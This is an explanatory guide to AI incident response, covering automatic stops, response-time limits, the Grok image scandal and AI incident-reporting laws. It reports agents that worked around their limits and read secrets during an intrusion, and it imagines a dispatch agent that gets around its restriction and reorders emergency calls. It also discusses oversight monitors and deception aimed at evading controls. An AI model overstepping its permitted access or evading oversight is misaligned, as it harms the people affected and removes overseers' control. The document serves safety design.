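Software should enforce the prohibitions wherever possible, so that an engineer doesn't have to refuse the chief executive in person. The company can keep logs in storage that doesn't allow deletion, require a second person's login to lower a rating, and lock the restart tool until both approvers have recorded their checks.

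### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for MAI, its own family of AI models, and opened a six-week consultation. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the draft's rules on human control. A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and may not hide its actions from human auditors. A model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition, and may not continue past it or restart without fresh authorisation.

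The draft also requires a model to fail its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called OpenAI's July intrusion "a warning shot" in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The agents in that case worked around their limits to finish a test. A customer who wants a model to follow this rule should make sure that the contract doesn't give the supplier a reason to want it broken, such as a bonus for every completed task.

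The draft was not yet used in training, and Microsoft planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide the development of models from 2027. According to Hennis, the code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and Microsoft calls it a north star rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today. Even a model trained on the final version might sometimes break it, so a deployer still needs a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, the refund agent's access to payments should be controlled by a payment service whose settings the agent can't change.

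### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the new system went live, it activated the old function, which kept placing orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

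While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that placed the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit either, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

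If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed the $2 million limit within about a second. That limit may have been too tight for an automatic stop, since the account also held positions from other sources. But an automatic stop at $100 million would still have ended the trading in about 40 seconds.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it was trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. A company could reasonably also prohibit responders from trying out a repair on a system that is still doing harm if they can stop it first.

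The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed the difference. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

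Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when another trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that it didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. When a company finds that one system needs an automatic stop, it should check which of its other systems lack one.

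### The parts of an automatic stop

An automatic stop needs a measured signal, a threshold, an action, a safe state in which to leave the system, and a reset. A well-known example is the market-wide circuit breaker on US stock exchanges, which halts trading when prices fall sharply.

| Part | Refund agent | US stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Refunds in the past hour, counted by the payment service | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close |
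| Threshold | £10,000 | 7% |
| Action | Withdraw the agent's access to payments | Halt trading |
| Safe state | The agent answers complaints and queues refunds for a person | Investors keep what they hold, and nobody trades |
| Reset | Two people approve a restart | Trading resumes after 15 minutes |

The stock market can restart by itself because the halt is meant to give people time to think, and falling prices are not usually a fault that someone has to repair. The refund agent would still be faulty after 15 minutes. It also shouldn't restart when the signal returns to normal, because the total for the past hour falls to zero within an hour of the payments stopping, and the restarted agent would begin paying out again.

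The payment service should count the refunds because a faulty agent may misreport its own actions. The count also has to stay accurate when the system is busy, which Knight's monitoring screen failed to do.

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A manual stop like this is useful for faults that nobody set a threshold for, but a person has to decide to use it. An agreement should therefore include both a manual stop and an automatic one.

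NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to have people and AI systems attack their control measures before relying on them. They recommend using AI attackers only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems.

### When nobody answers the page

The £10,000 stop would not have ended the incident at 02:10, because the agent was paying out only £90 a minute, or £5,400 an hour. A higher payment rate would trip the stop, but a slow, steady loss could continue all night. The company also needs a default on silence, an action that happens automatically if no authorised person answers in time.

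Suppose that on another night the same fault occurs and neither the duty manager nor the deputy wakes up.

- **02:10:** Refunds for the past hour pass £5,000. The monitoring software pages the duty manager and starts a ten-minute timer.
- **02:13:** The software pages the deputy.
- **02:20:** Nobody has made a decision. The software withdraws the agent's access to payments and queues new refunds for a person.
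- **02:21:** The software tells the retailer's payments manager about the stop, records that it happened by default, and keeps paging the supplier.

The agent pays out £900 in those ten minutes. If it had been allowed to keep running when no one responded, it would have paid out £32,400 by 08:10.

Pressing "acknowledge" shouldn't cancel the timer, because someone can press it and fall asleep again. Only a recorded decision to stop the payments or leave them running should cancel it. A deputy who wakes at 02:25 can start investigating, but needs a second approval to turn the payments back on, as after any other stop.

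The timer should run separately from the paging service, so that the agent still stops if a page never arrives. The company should review every stop that happens by default. A duty manager who doesn't want the blame for a stop might let the timer run out, which wastes ten minutes. It would be worse if silence left the agent running, because then a manager could keep a profitable system going without having to defend the decision.

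A ten-minute response is acceptable when losses run at £90 a minute. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, ten minutes would have cost about $100 million, so a system that can do harm that quickly has to stop automatically before it pages anyone.

### AI agents that respond to incidents

An AI agent can answer a page within seconds, so a company may be tempted to let it decide for a manager who is asleep. Google already uses AI agents to help run its services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes what Google's site reliability engineers, who keep those services running, allow the agents to do.

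| Situation | What Google's agents may do |
|---|---|
| Investigating an alert | Read data and suggest a cause without approval |
| Minor incident of a well-defined kind | Carry out a fix without approval |
| Critical operation | Propose a fix, which a person must approve |
| Risk unusually high at that moment | Wait for approval, even for a fix normally allowed without it |
| Cause unclear or outside the agent's limits | Pass the incident to a person, with a record of the investigation |

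Taking a group of servers out of use may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the remaining servers are busy. The agent that proposes a fix can't carry it out directly. It sends a request to a separate control system, which simulates the change, checks that it relates to an open incident and checks for other changes under way. If the risk is too high, the control system sends the change to an engineer for approval. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all the agents' actions, block new ones or withdraw their permission to act alone.

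An agent at first needs approval for every fix, and may act alone on particular kinds of incident only after a sustained record of success. This condition is sensible, but meeting it takes a long record. An agent that gets 3% of its fixes wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong, engineers would need to see about 3,000 correct fixes in a row. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's main response agent has handled thousands of incidents, but they don't give its error rate.

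Agents' permissions also tend to expand for reasons unrelated to safety. Google expects its developers to produce up to four times as much code with AI, and wants to support them without spending more on operations. Engineers who approve hundreds of correct fixes will start to find the approval step pointless, and each small extension of an agent's permissions will look much like the last. An agreement can slow this by listing every action an agent may take alone, naming the person who approved it, and making each permission expire after, say, 90 days. The agent may request more access but may not grant it.

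Papapanagiotou and colleagues also argue that trying to preserve engineers' manual skills is counterproductive when manual work no longer scales, and that engineers should instead design the agents' limits. But pressing the Red Button in a large outage leaves people to finish the repair by hand. A company that gives its agents this much freedom should have its engineers regularly handle incidents without the agents.

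### When stopping does harm

The best argument against absolute rules is that stopping a system can itself injure people. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor. If the software cut off the insulin when the readings failed, a person with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours, so these pumps generally return to a preset dose. In a chemical plant, switching off an AI system that controls the cooling could let a reaction overheat, so the plant needs a simpler controller that can take over.

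These cases are an objection to treating "off" as the only safe state, but a much weaker one to automatic stops in general. The people who run the equipment should choose the safe state and practise switching to it. If they can't find one, the company shouldn't give an AI system control of the equipment. The rule against resisting shutdown can also allow a model to give warnings, such as that stopping now would leave a payment half finished, as long as it stops when told to.

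A stop that trips too easily is also dangerous, because people learn to disable it. Before the explosion that killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, said the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice.

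Even a small error rate can produce that kind of frustration. If a stop checks its signal every minute and wrongly trips once in 10,000 checks, it will halt a healthy system about once a week. Requiring two bad readings in a row would remove nearly all of these false stops if the errors were independent, but it would do little about a broken sensor. Waiting the extra minute would cost the retailer £90 but would have cost Knight about $10 million.

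Staff sometimes have to disable an automatic stop for maintenance. The agreement should allow this only when no incident is under way, another safeguard is in place, and the stop is set to switch back on automatically at a specified time. If staff keep asking to disable the same stop, its threshold is probably wrong, and the engineers should correct it before someone disables the stop without asking.

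## Setting response times

The faulty refund agent loses £90 a minute, and its supplier has ten minutes to decide whether to stop payments. To set a time limit for another system, a drafter has to decide which delay it covers and how much harm can happen in that time.

### Six clocks

An incident involves at least six delays, and each can have its own limit. The times below are for the night the deputy stopped the refund agent.

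| Clock | Starts | Stops | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First harmful act | First alert | 01:15 to 02:10 (55 minutes) |
| Acknowledgement | First alert | A responsible person confirms receipt | 02:10 to 02:14 (4 minutes) |
| Decision | Acknowledgement | Someone decides whether to stop the system | 02:14 to 02:16 (2 minutes) |
| Containment | Decision | The harm stops growing | 02:16 to 02:17 (1 minute) |
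| Repair | Containment | Engineers have fixed and tested the system | 02:17 to 16:00 (nearly 14 hours) |
| Notification | First alert | The retailer hears about it | 02:10 to 08:30 (over 6 hours) |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a four-minute response, although the faulty refunds went on for 62 minutes. Halving the acknowledgement time would have saved about £180, and halving the detection time would have saved nearly £2,500, but the retailer would not have been told any sooner in either case.

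In May 2026 the social network X promised to review UK users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, accepted the commitment. X's first quarterly figures met its targets. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed such content. X could keep its promise to review reports quickly without taking illegal posts down quickly.

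A response time can also understate the delay if the clock starts late. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion. If an agent misbehaves in the first minute of a six-hour interaction, the review could come almost six and a half hours later.

Even careful documents can be inconsistent about when an incident starts. Under the *Incident Response Guide* for Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, an incident begins when someone becomes aware of it. Yet the guide also calls for teams to record how long the incident had been going on before then, which by that definition would always be zero. An agreement should therefore count response times from "the first harmful act" or "the first alert" rather than "the start of the incident".

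### Working out a limit from the harm

It is better to base response times on the most harm that the parties are willing to accept than to copy a limit of 15 minutes or 24 hours from another contract. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that banks already do something similar. The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", which define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

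If harm grows at a constant rate r, the harm before containment is r multiplied by the total delay. This gives the longest acceptable delay:

Longest delay = tolerable harm ÷ r

Suppose the retailer can tolerate losing £6,000 in one incident. At £90 a minute, it has about 67 minutes from the first bad refund to contain the incident. The trigger fires only after it has lost £5,000, which takes nearly 56 minutes, so about 11 remain. If deciding takes the full ten minutes allowed, about one minute is left to carry out the stop.

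If the retailer could tolerate a loss of only £4,000, no response time would be short enough, because the loss would exceed that before anyone got the alert. The parties would have to lower the trigger.

The calculation should use the fastest rate the system can reach. An agent paying out £500 a minute would go from £5,000 to £6,000 in two minutes, before the duty manager could respond. The parties could have the payment service cap refunds at £100 a minute and queue the rest, instead of requiring the manager to respond faster. The last £1,000 would then take at least ten minutes to pay out, although some customers would wait longer for refunds during a busy sale.

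### Harm that accelerates

Harm often speeds up. Customers may tell each other about a trick that makes the agent pay, or an intruder may find passwords that open more machines, as OpenAI's agents did in under 13 hours at Hugging Face. If the rate starts at r and doubles every d minutes, the formula becomes:

Longest delay = d × log₂(1 + tolerable harm × 0.693 ÷ (r × d))

Suppose the refund agent starts by losing £90 a minute and that rate doubles every ten minutes. The retailer reaches its £6,000 tolerance after about 25 minutes instead of 67. The £5,000 trigger fires after about 23 minutes, and by the end of the manager's ten minutes the loss is roughly £11,300. Doubling the tolerance to £12,000 would add less than nine minutes. When harm grows like this, detecting it earlier helps much more than raising the tolerance.

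No response time can limit harm that happens all at once. An agent that emails a customer database to a stranger does most of the damage in the first second, so the company has to block the action beforehand.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owns X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Gomez, Harré and colleagues, citing the research group AI Forensics, report a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour.

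The figure appears to come from an analysis by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report. It is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, not a peak. Oh counted "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images, which may include some that their subjects agreed to.

Two estimates over longer periods are higher. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated about 3 million in 11 days, but included images of men and children and counted swimwear as sexualised. The group didn't study the prompts, so it couldn't judge consent.

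| Estimate | Images per hour | After 15 minutes | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 6,700 | 1,675 | 26,800 | 160,800 |
| Conger and colleagues | About 8,300 | 2,075 | 33,200 | 199,200 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | About 11,400 | 2,850 | 45,600 | 273,600 |

X took much longer than 24 hours. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety team gave its first official response on 3 January, blaming users for the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and announcing no fix. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which greatly reduced the number of images.

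DW reported that X said on 14 January it had stopped all users from getting the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing. The next day, Matthews (2026) wrote in the Washington Times that free users could still edit images, though X had said that only subscribers could. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that on X, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. But users could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app.

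Counting from 31 December, X took three days to respond publicly, eight to contain part of the harm and 14 to announce a broader block. At Oh's rate, that is almost 1.3 million images in the first eight days.

X needed a deadline for deciding what to do about Grok's image feature, a requirement to stop the feature if nobody decided in time, and a rule against choosing to let the images continue. Slow detection probably wasn't the main problem, since Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, and X's owner was taking part. A deadline for acknowledging the problem would also have achieved little, because X acknowledged it on 3 January and left the feature running.

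Containment also required removing the images already posted. A woman whom The Star calls Maddie reported altered photos of herself to X and never got a reply, and the images were still up when the article came out. If every image stays up, people's exposure grows faster than the number of images. At 6,700 new images an hour, they would have been online for a combined 482,400 hours after half a day and about 1.9 million hours after a full day. Doubling the delay quadruples this measure of harm, so X also needed a time limit for removing the images.

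### When people are too slow

If a company were willing to accept 1,000 such images, it would have nine minutes from the first image to containment at Oh's rate, and about five at the Center for Countering Digital Hate's rate. The refund agent's deputy was quick and still took six minutes from the alert to the decision. If detection also takes a few minutes, a person will usually miss the limit at either rate.

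The company can decide whether a stop has to be automatic by subtracting detection time from the longest acceptable delay. If the remainder is shorter than the response time its staff have achieved in unannounced night drills, software must make the stop, and a person should decide only about restarting. For example, X could have set software to switch off the editing of people's photos when the number of sexualised images in an hour passed a limit. Outsiders counted these images with AI tools, so X could probably have done so too.

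The tolerable number of sexualised images of children is zero, so the formula gives a delay of zero. Only a check before the image appears can meet that limit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made more than 23,000 such images in 11 days, or about one every 41 seconds.

Google gives a good reason to be wary of very short limits. Its security responders investigate fully before repairing anything, because an attacker who notices the repair may hide or destroy systems. Google lists taking systems offline too early as a common mistake. It also observes that reviews rarely show that reacting five minutes sooner would have improved a security response.

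That advice fits a human intruder with hidden ways back in better than it fits a company's own agents, which the company may be able to halt all at once, before they can react. While OpenAI's responders were investigating on 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets. Google itself makes an exception for imminent and clearly identifiable risks. As a useful middle course, Login.gov recommends cutting a compromised machine's network traffic but leaving the machine running so that investigators can examine it.

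An agreement can therefore set a short time limit for the company's own agents and let the incident lead extend it for a recorded reason when an outside attacker may be involved.

### Outages and declines in quality

Engineers can often repair an outage in minutes. Anthropic's status page *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that when several Claude models were returning errors on 22 June 2026, the company was investigating at 19:14 UTC, had a fix in place by 19:20 and considered the incident resolved at 19:45. The page doesn't give the time of the first error, so the six minutes from 19:14 to 19:20 don't include any delay in detection.

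A problem at Anthropic in August and September 2025 developed much more slowly, as three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
| Stray characters and obvious coding errors in answers | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
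| Faulty calculation of the likeliest next words | 25–26 August | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation and didn't start investigating until late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

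Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users hadn't sent as feedback. The third fault was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Meeting a deadline for repairing faults like these would depend mostly on luck. The deadline could also reward a superficial fix. In December 2024 Anthropic found a related error and added a workaround, which would have satisfied a repair deadline. But the workaround hid a deeper fault, which appeared when engineers removed the workaround the following August.

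Teams can contain a fault without diagnosing it. Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI also began with containment when a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during internal use. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

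For a decline in quality, a contract could start the response period when complaints exceed an agreed tolerance. The supplier would have one working day to acknowledge the problem and three to undo its recent changes or offer customers an older version. Undoing the traffic change of 29 August would probably have reduced the first fault to a small share of requests again, even before anyone understood it. The repair itself can have scheduled progress reports instead of a deadline.

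### Averages and percentiles

X promised Ofcom that it would review reports in an average of no more than 24 hours, measured over three months, and review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. The second commitment is a percentile target, which sets a time limit for a stated share of cases.

If X reviewed 85 of 100 reports in two hours each and the other 15 in 140 hours each, the average would be 22.7 hours. X would meet both targets, though 15 people would wait nearly six days. X could also meet both targets over the three months despite one very slow week. Suppose X received the same number of reports each week, and each review took ten hours in 12 of the weeks but 190 hours, or almost eight days, in the thirteenth. The average would be just under 24 hours, and X would have reviewed 92% of reports within 48 hours.

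Averages track total harm better than percentiles do when harm grows at the same steady rate in every incident, because a percentile ignores how late the slowest responses are. Neither limits the harm from a single incident, so a contract for incident response should also set a maximum response time, enforced by an automatic stop. The percentile can then show how often people act before the automatic stop does.

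### Login.gov's response times

Few organisations publish their limits in as much detail as Login.gov, which sets different rules for three levels of severity.

| Severity | Example | When responders may disrupt the service | Hours of work | Progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Confirmed breach of personal data | At once, without permission | Usually round the clock | At least hourly |
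| Medium | Suspected breach of personal data | After consulting the service's leaders, or without them if nobody can reach them within an hour | Business hours | About twice a day |
| Low | Attempted break-in at a test system | Only once everyone agrees | Business hours | About daily |

At every level, responders must tell the security team of Login.gov's parent agency within an hour of finding a possible incident. Google notes that customers now often ask for notice of a potential security problem within 24 hours of detection or sooner. Organisations can promise quick notice because they control when they send it, whereas the time a repair takes depends partly on the fault. Login.gov accordingly asks teams to record how long containment took but sets no limit on it.

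The one-hour rule for medium incidents is a good model because it keeps an unreachable manager from blocking a stop. However, it only permits responders to act, so a nervous team could still wait. It is also too slow for most AI agents. A suspected breach counts as medium, and a suspicion may be all anyone has in the first hour of an AI incident. OpenAI's 30-minute target for its most severe alerts suits agents better because the default is to pause.

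### Night cover and the cost of a faster promise

A promise to respond "within 30 minutes during business hours" can be almost worthless. If the refund agent went wrong at 17:30 on a Friday, after the office had closed, the supplier could respond at 09:30 on Monday and keep its promise. By then the agent would have paid out about £345,000.

Keeping one person awake and on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people, and five or six with holidays and illness. A long incident needs more. Login.gov recommends shifts of about three hours and has four main roles: a coordinator, a technical lead, someone to handle outside communication and a note-taker. Filling all four for 24 hours takes 32 shifts, or 16 people working two shifts each. A small supplier can't staff that, so it needs an automatic stop that makes the situation safe enough to leave until morning.

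Promising a faster response may also cost more than it saves. The duty manager can meet a ten-minute limit from bed, but a two-minute limit would probably require someone awake at a desk. If that takes five people at £60,000 each, the supplier pays £300,000 a year to respond eight minutes sooner, which saves £720 per incident. The supplier would break even only if there were more than 400 such incidents a year. People on a two-minute limit may also acknowledge alerts before reading them.

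Lowering the trigger from £5,000 to £4,000 would save about £1,000 per incident without any new staff. It would also wake the duty manager for more false alarms, so the supplier should first check how often refunds pass £4,000 in an hour over a few months of ordinary nights.

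## Meeting the reporting deadlines in law

A company can choose most of its response times, but legislators have set deadlines for reporting the most serious AI incidents to the authorities. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. None of the US or EU laws described here would cover the refund agent's fault, which cost a retailer a few thousand pounds and injured nobody, so the supplier's duty to report it would come from its contract.

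### Who must report, to whom and how soon

The state deadlines below come from the texts of California's SB 53 (2025), archived by AGORA; the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Clock start | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
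| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
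| All three states, if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovering the danger | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulator, or sometimes the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |
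| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | As for Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | August 2025 |

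A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models but don't require them.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives no number of days for reporting. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that choose to sign it to show that they comply. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

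Lawyers can disagree about when the Article 73 deadlines start. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says they start once a provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found at least a likely causal link to its system. The Act can be read more strictly, because it requires a report immediately after the provider finds such a link, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A cautious provider should therefore start counting when it becomes aware of the incident.

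### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of these four events.

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
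4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

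The EU threshold is much lower. Under the Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague. The states' definitions also leave "loss of control" undefined.

### Dates and texts that have changed

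The EU has postponed Article 73 in practice. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* confirms that the grace period covers serious-incident reporting. The European Commission's announcement of its draft guidance on Article 73 gives the date as August 2026, which is now out of date.

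The amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to Abreu Advogados, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises must report to that office. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with a new version that takes effect in January. The state opened an online portal for large developers to register on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In Illinois, a few duties, including independent audits, start in 2028. The rest start in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins.

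### Reporting is not containment

All these deadlines are for notifying the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it sets no deadline for stopping one. According to Taylor Wessing, Article 73 requires a provider to investigate at once, assess the risk and take corrective action, also without a fixed time limit for containment.

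A developer could therefore leave a harmful agent running for two weeks, report it on the fifteenth day and still meet California's reporting deadline, though the developer might well be liable for the harm under other laws. A response commitment that promises only to "comply with all applicable incident reporting laws" gives the customer no assurance that anyone will stop the system.

### One incident against every clock

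Suppose a frontier developer sells ambulance services an agent that recommends the order in which to answer emergency calls. Only a dispatcher may change the order. An incident happens in March 2028, when every rule in the table applies. For simplicity, suppose also that the incident falls within the scope of every rule.

- **Monday 6 March, 09:00:** The agent finds a way around the restriction and starts reordering calls itself.
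- **Monday, 12:00:** A dispatcher notices. The developer withdraws the agent's access to the call list within ten minutes.
- **Tuesday 7 March, 09:00:** An ambulance service tells the developer that a patient died after a long wait. The records suggest that the agent moved the patient's call down the list, but a dispatcher might have done it.
- **Friday 10 March, 15:00:** Engineers confirm that the agent moved the call.

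| Rule | Deadline if the clock starts on Tuesday | Deadline if it starts on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 72 hours | Friday 10 March, 09:00 | Monday 13 March, 15:00 |
| New York, 72 hours | Friday 10 March, 09:00 | Monday 13 March, 15:00 |
| EU, 10 days for a death | 17 March | 20 March |
| California, 15 days | 22 March | 25 March |

If the developer reasonably believed on Tuesday that its agent had caused the death, the Illinois deadline passed six hours before the engineers were sure. The New York law counts from determination or reasonable belief, so the developer might argue that its time ran from Friday, when it determined what had happened, but it would risk a court reading "or" against it. California's word "discovering" leaves even more room for argument, though the start date matters less there because the developer has 15 days to report.

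The 24-hour rule could also apply. If another ambulance service were still using the same version of the agent on Tuesday morning, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority by 09:00 on Wednesday. Stopping the agent everywhere on Monday might remove the imminent danger, so fast containment can also make the legal duties easier to meet.

The developer's duties can also conflict. Engineers will want to repair the agent on Wednesday, but Article 73 restricts changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until the provider has told the authorities. Withdrawing the agent's access to the call list doesn't raise this problem, because it leaves the agent unchanged. Before repairing anything, the developer should save a complete copy of the system and send the EU authority a first report, even if that is more than a week before the ten-day deadline.

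The developer should then send reports to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on Friday, and could send the same facts to California. The reports can be short. Illinois requires the date, a plain statement of what happened and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer could write that the agent may have reordered emergency calls without permission, that a patient whose call moved down the list has died, and that it has not confirmed the cause of either event. All three states allow amended reports, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report. SB 53 and the Illinois law prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

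A response agreement should name the person who decides when a reasonable belief exists, and require that person to record the time. Without that record, a company that suspected an incident on the first day but took a week to determine that one had occurred has little evidence to show a regulator.

### Are 72 hours too short?

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, amid pressure from industry groups. The final compromise kept the 72-hour deadline, which Fisher Phillips calls one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

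The case for a short deadline is that one company's incident may be the first sign of a problem that others share. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets regulators spot dangerous patterns. A warning after 15 days is of little use against fast-moving agents. Even 72 hours is slow, though a warning by then could still help companies that the agents haven't reached.

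The law requires only a few basic facts within 72 hours. Opponents fear that a company reporting this early may blame the wrong cause or report an ordinary software fault as a loss of control, but it can correct the facts later. They also fear that the people writing the report may be the ones trying to contain the incident, but somebody other than the incident lead can write down the facts. These objections would be strong if the law required a full explanation by then.

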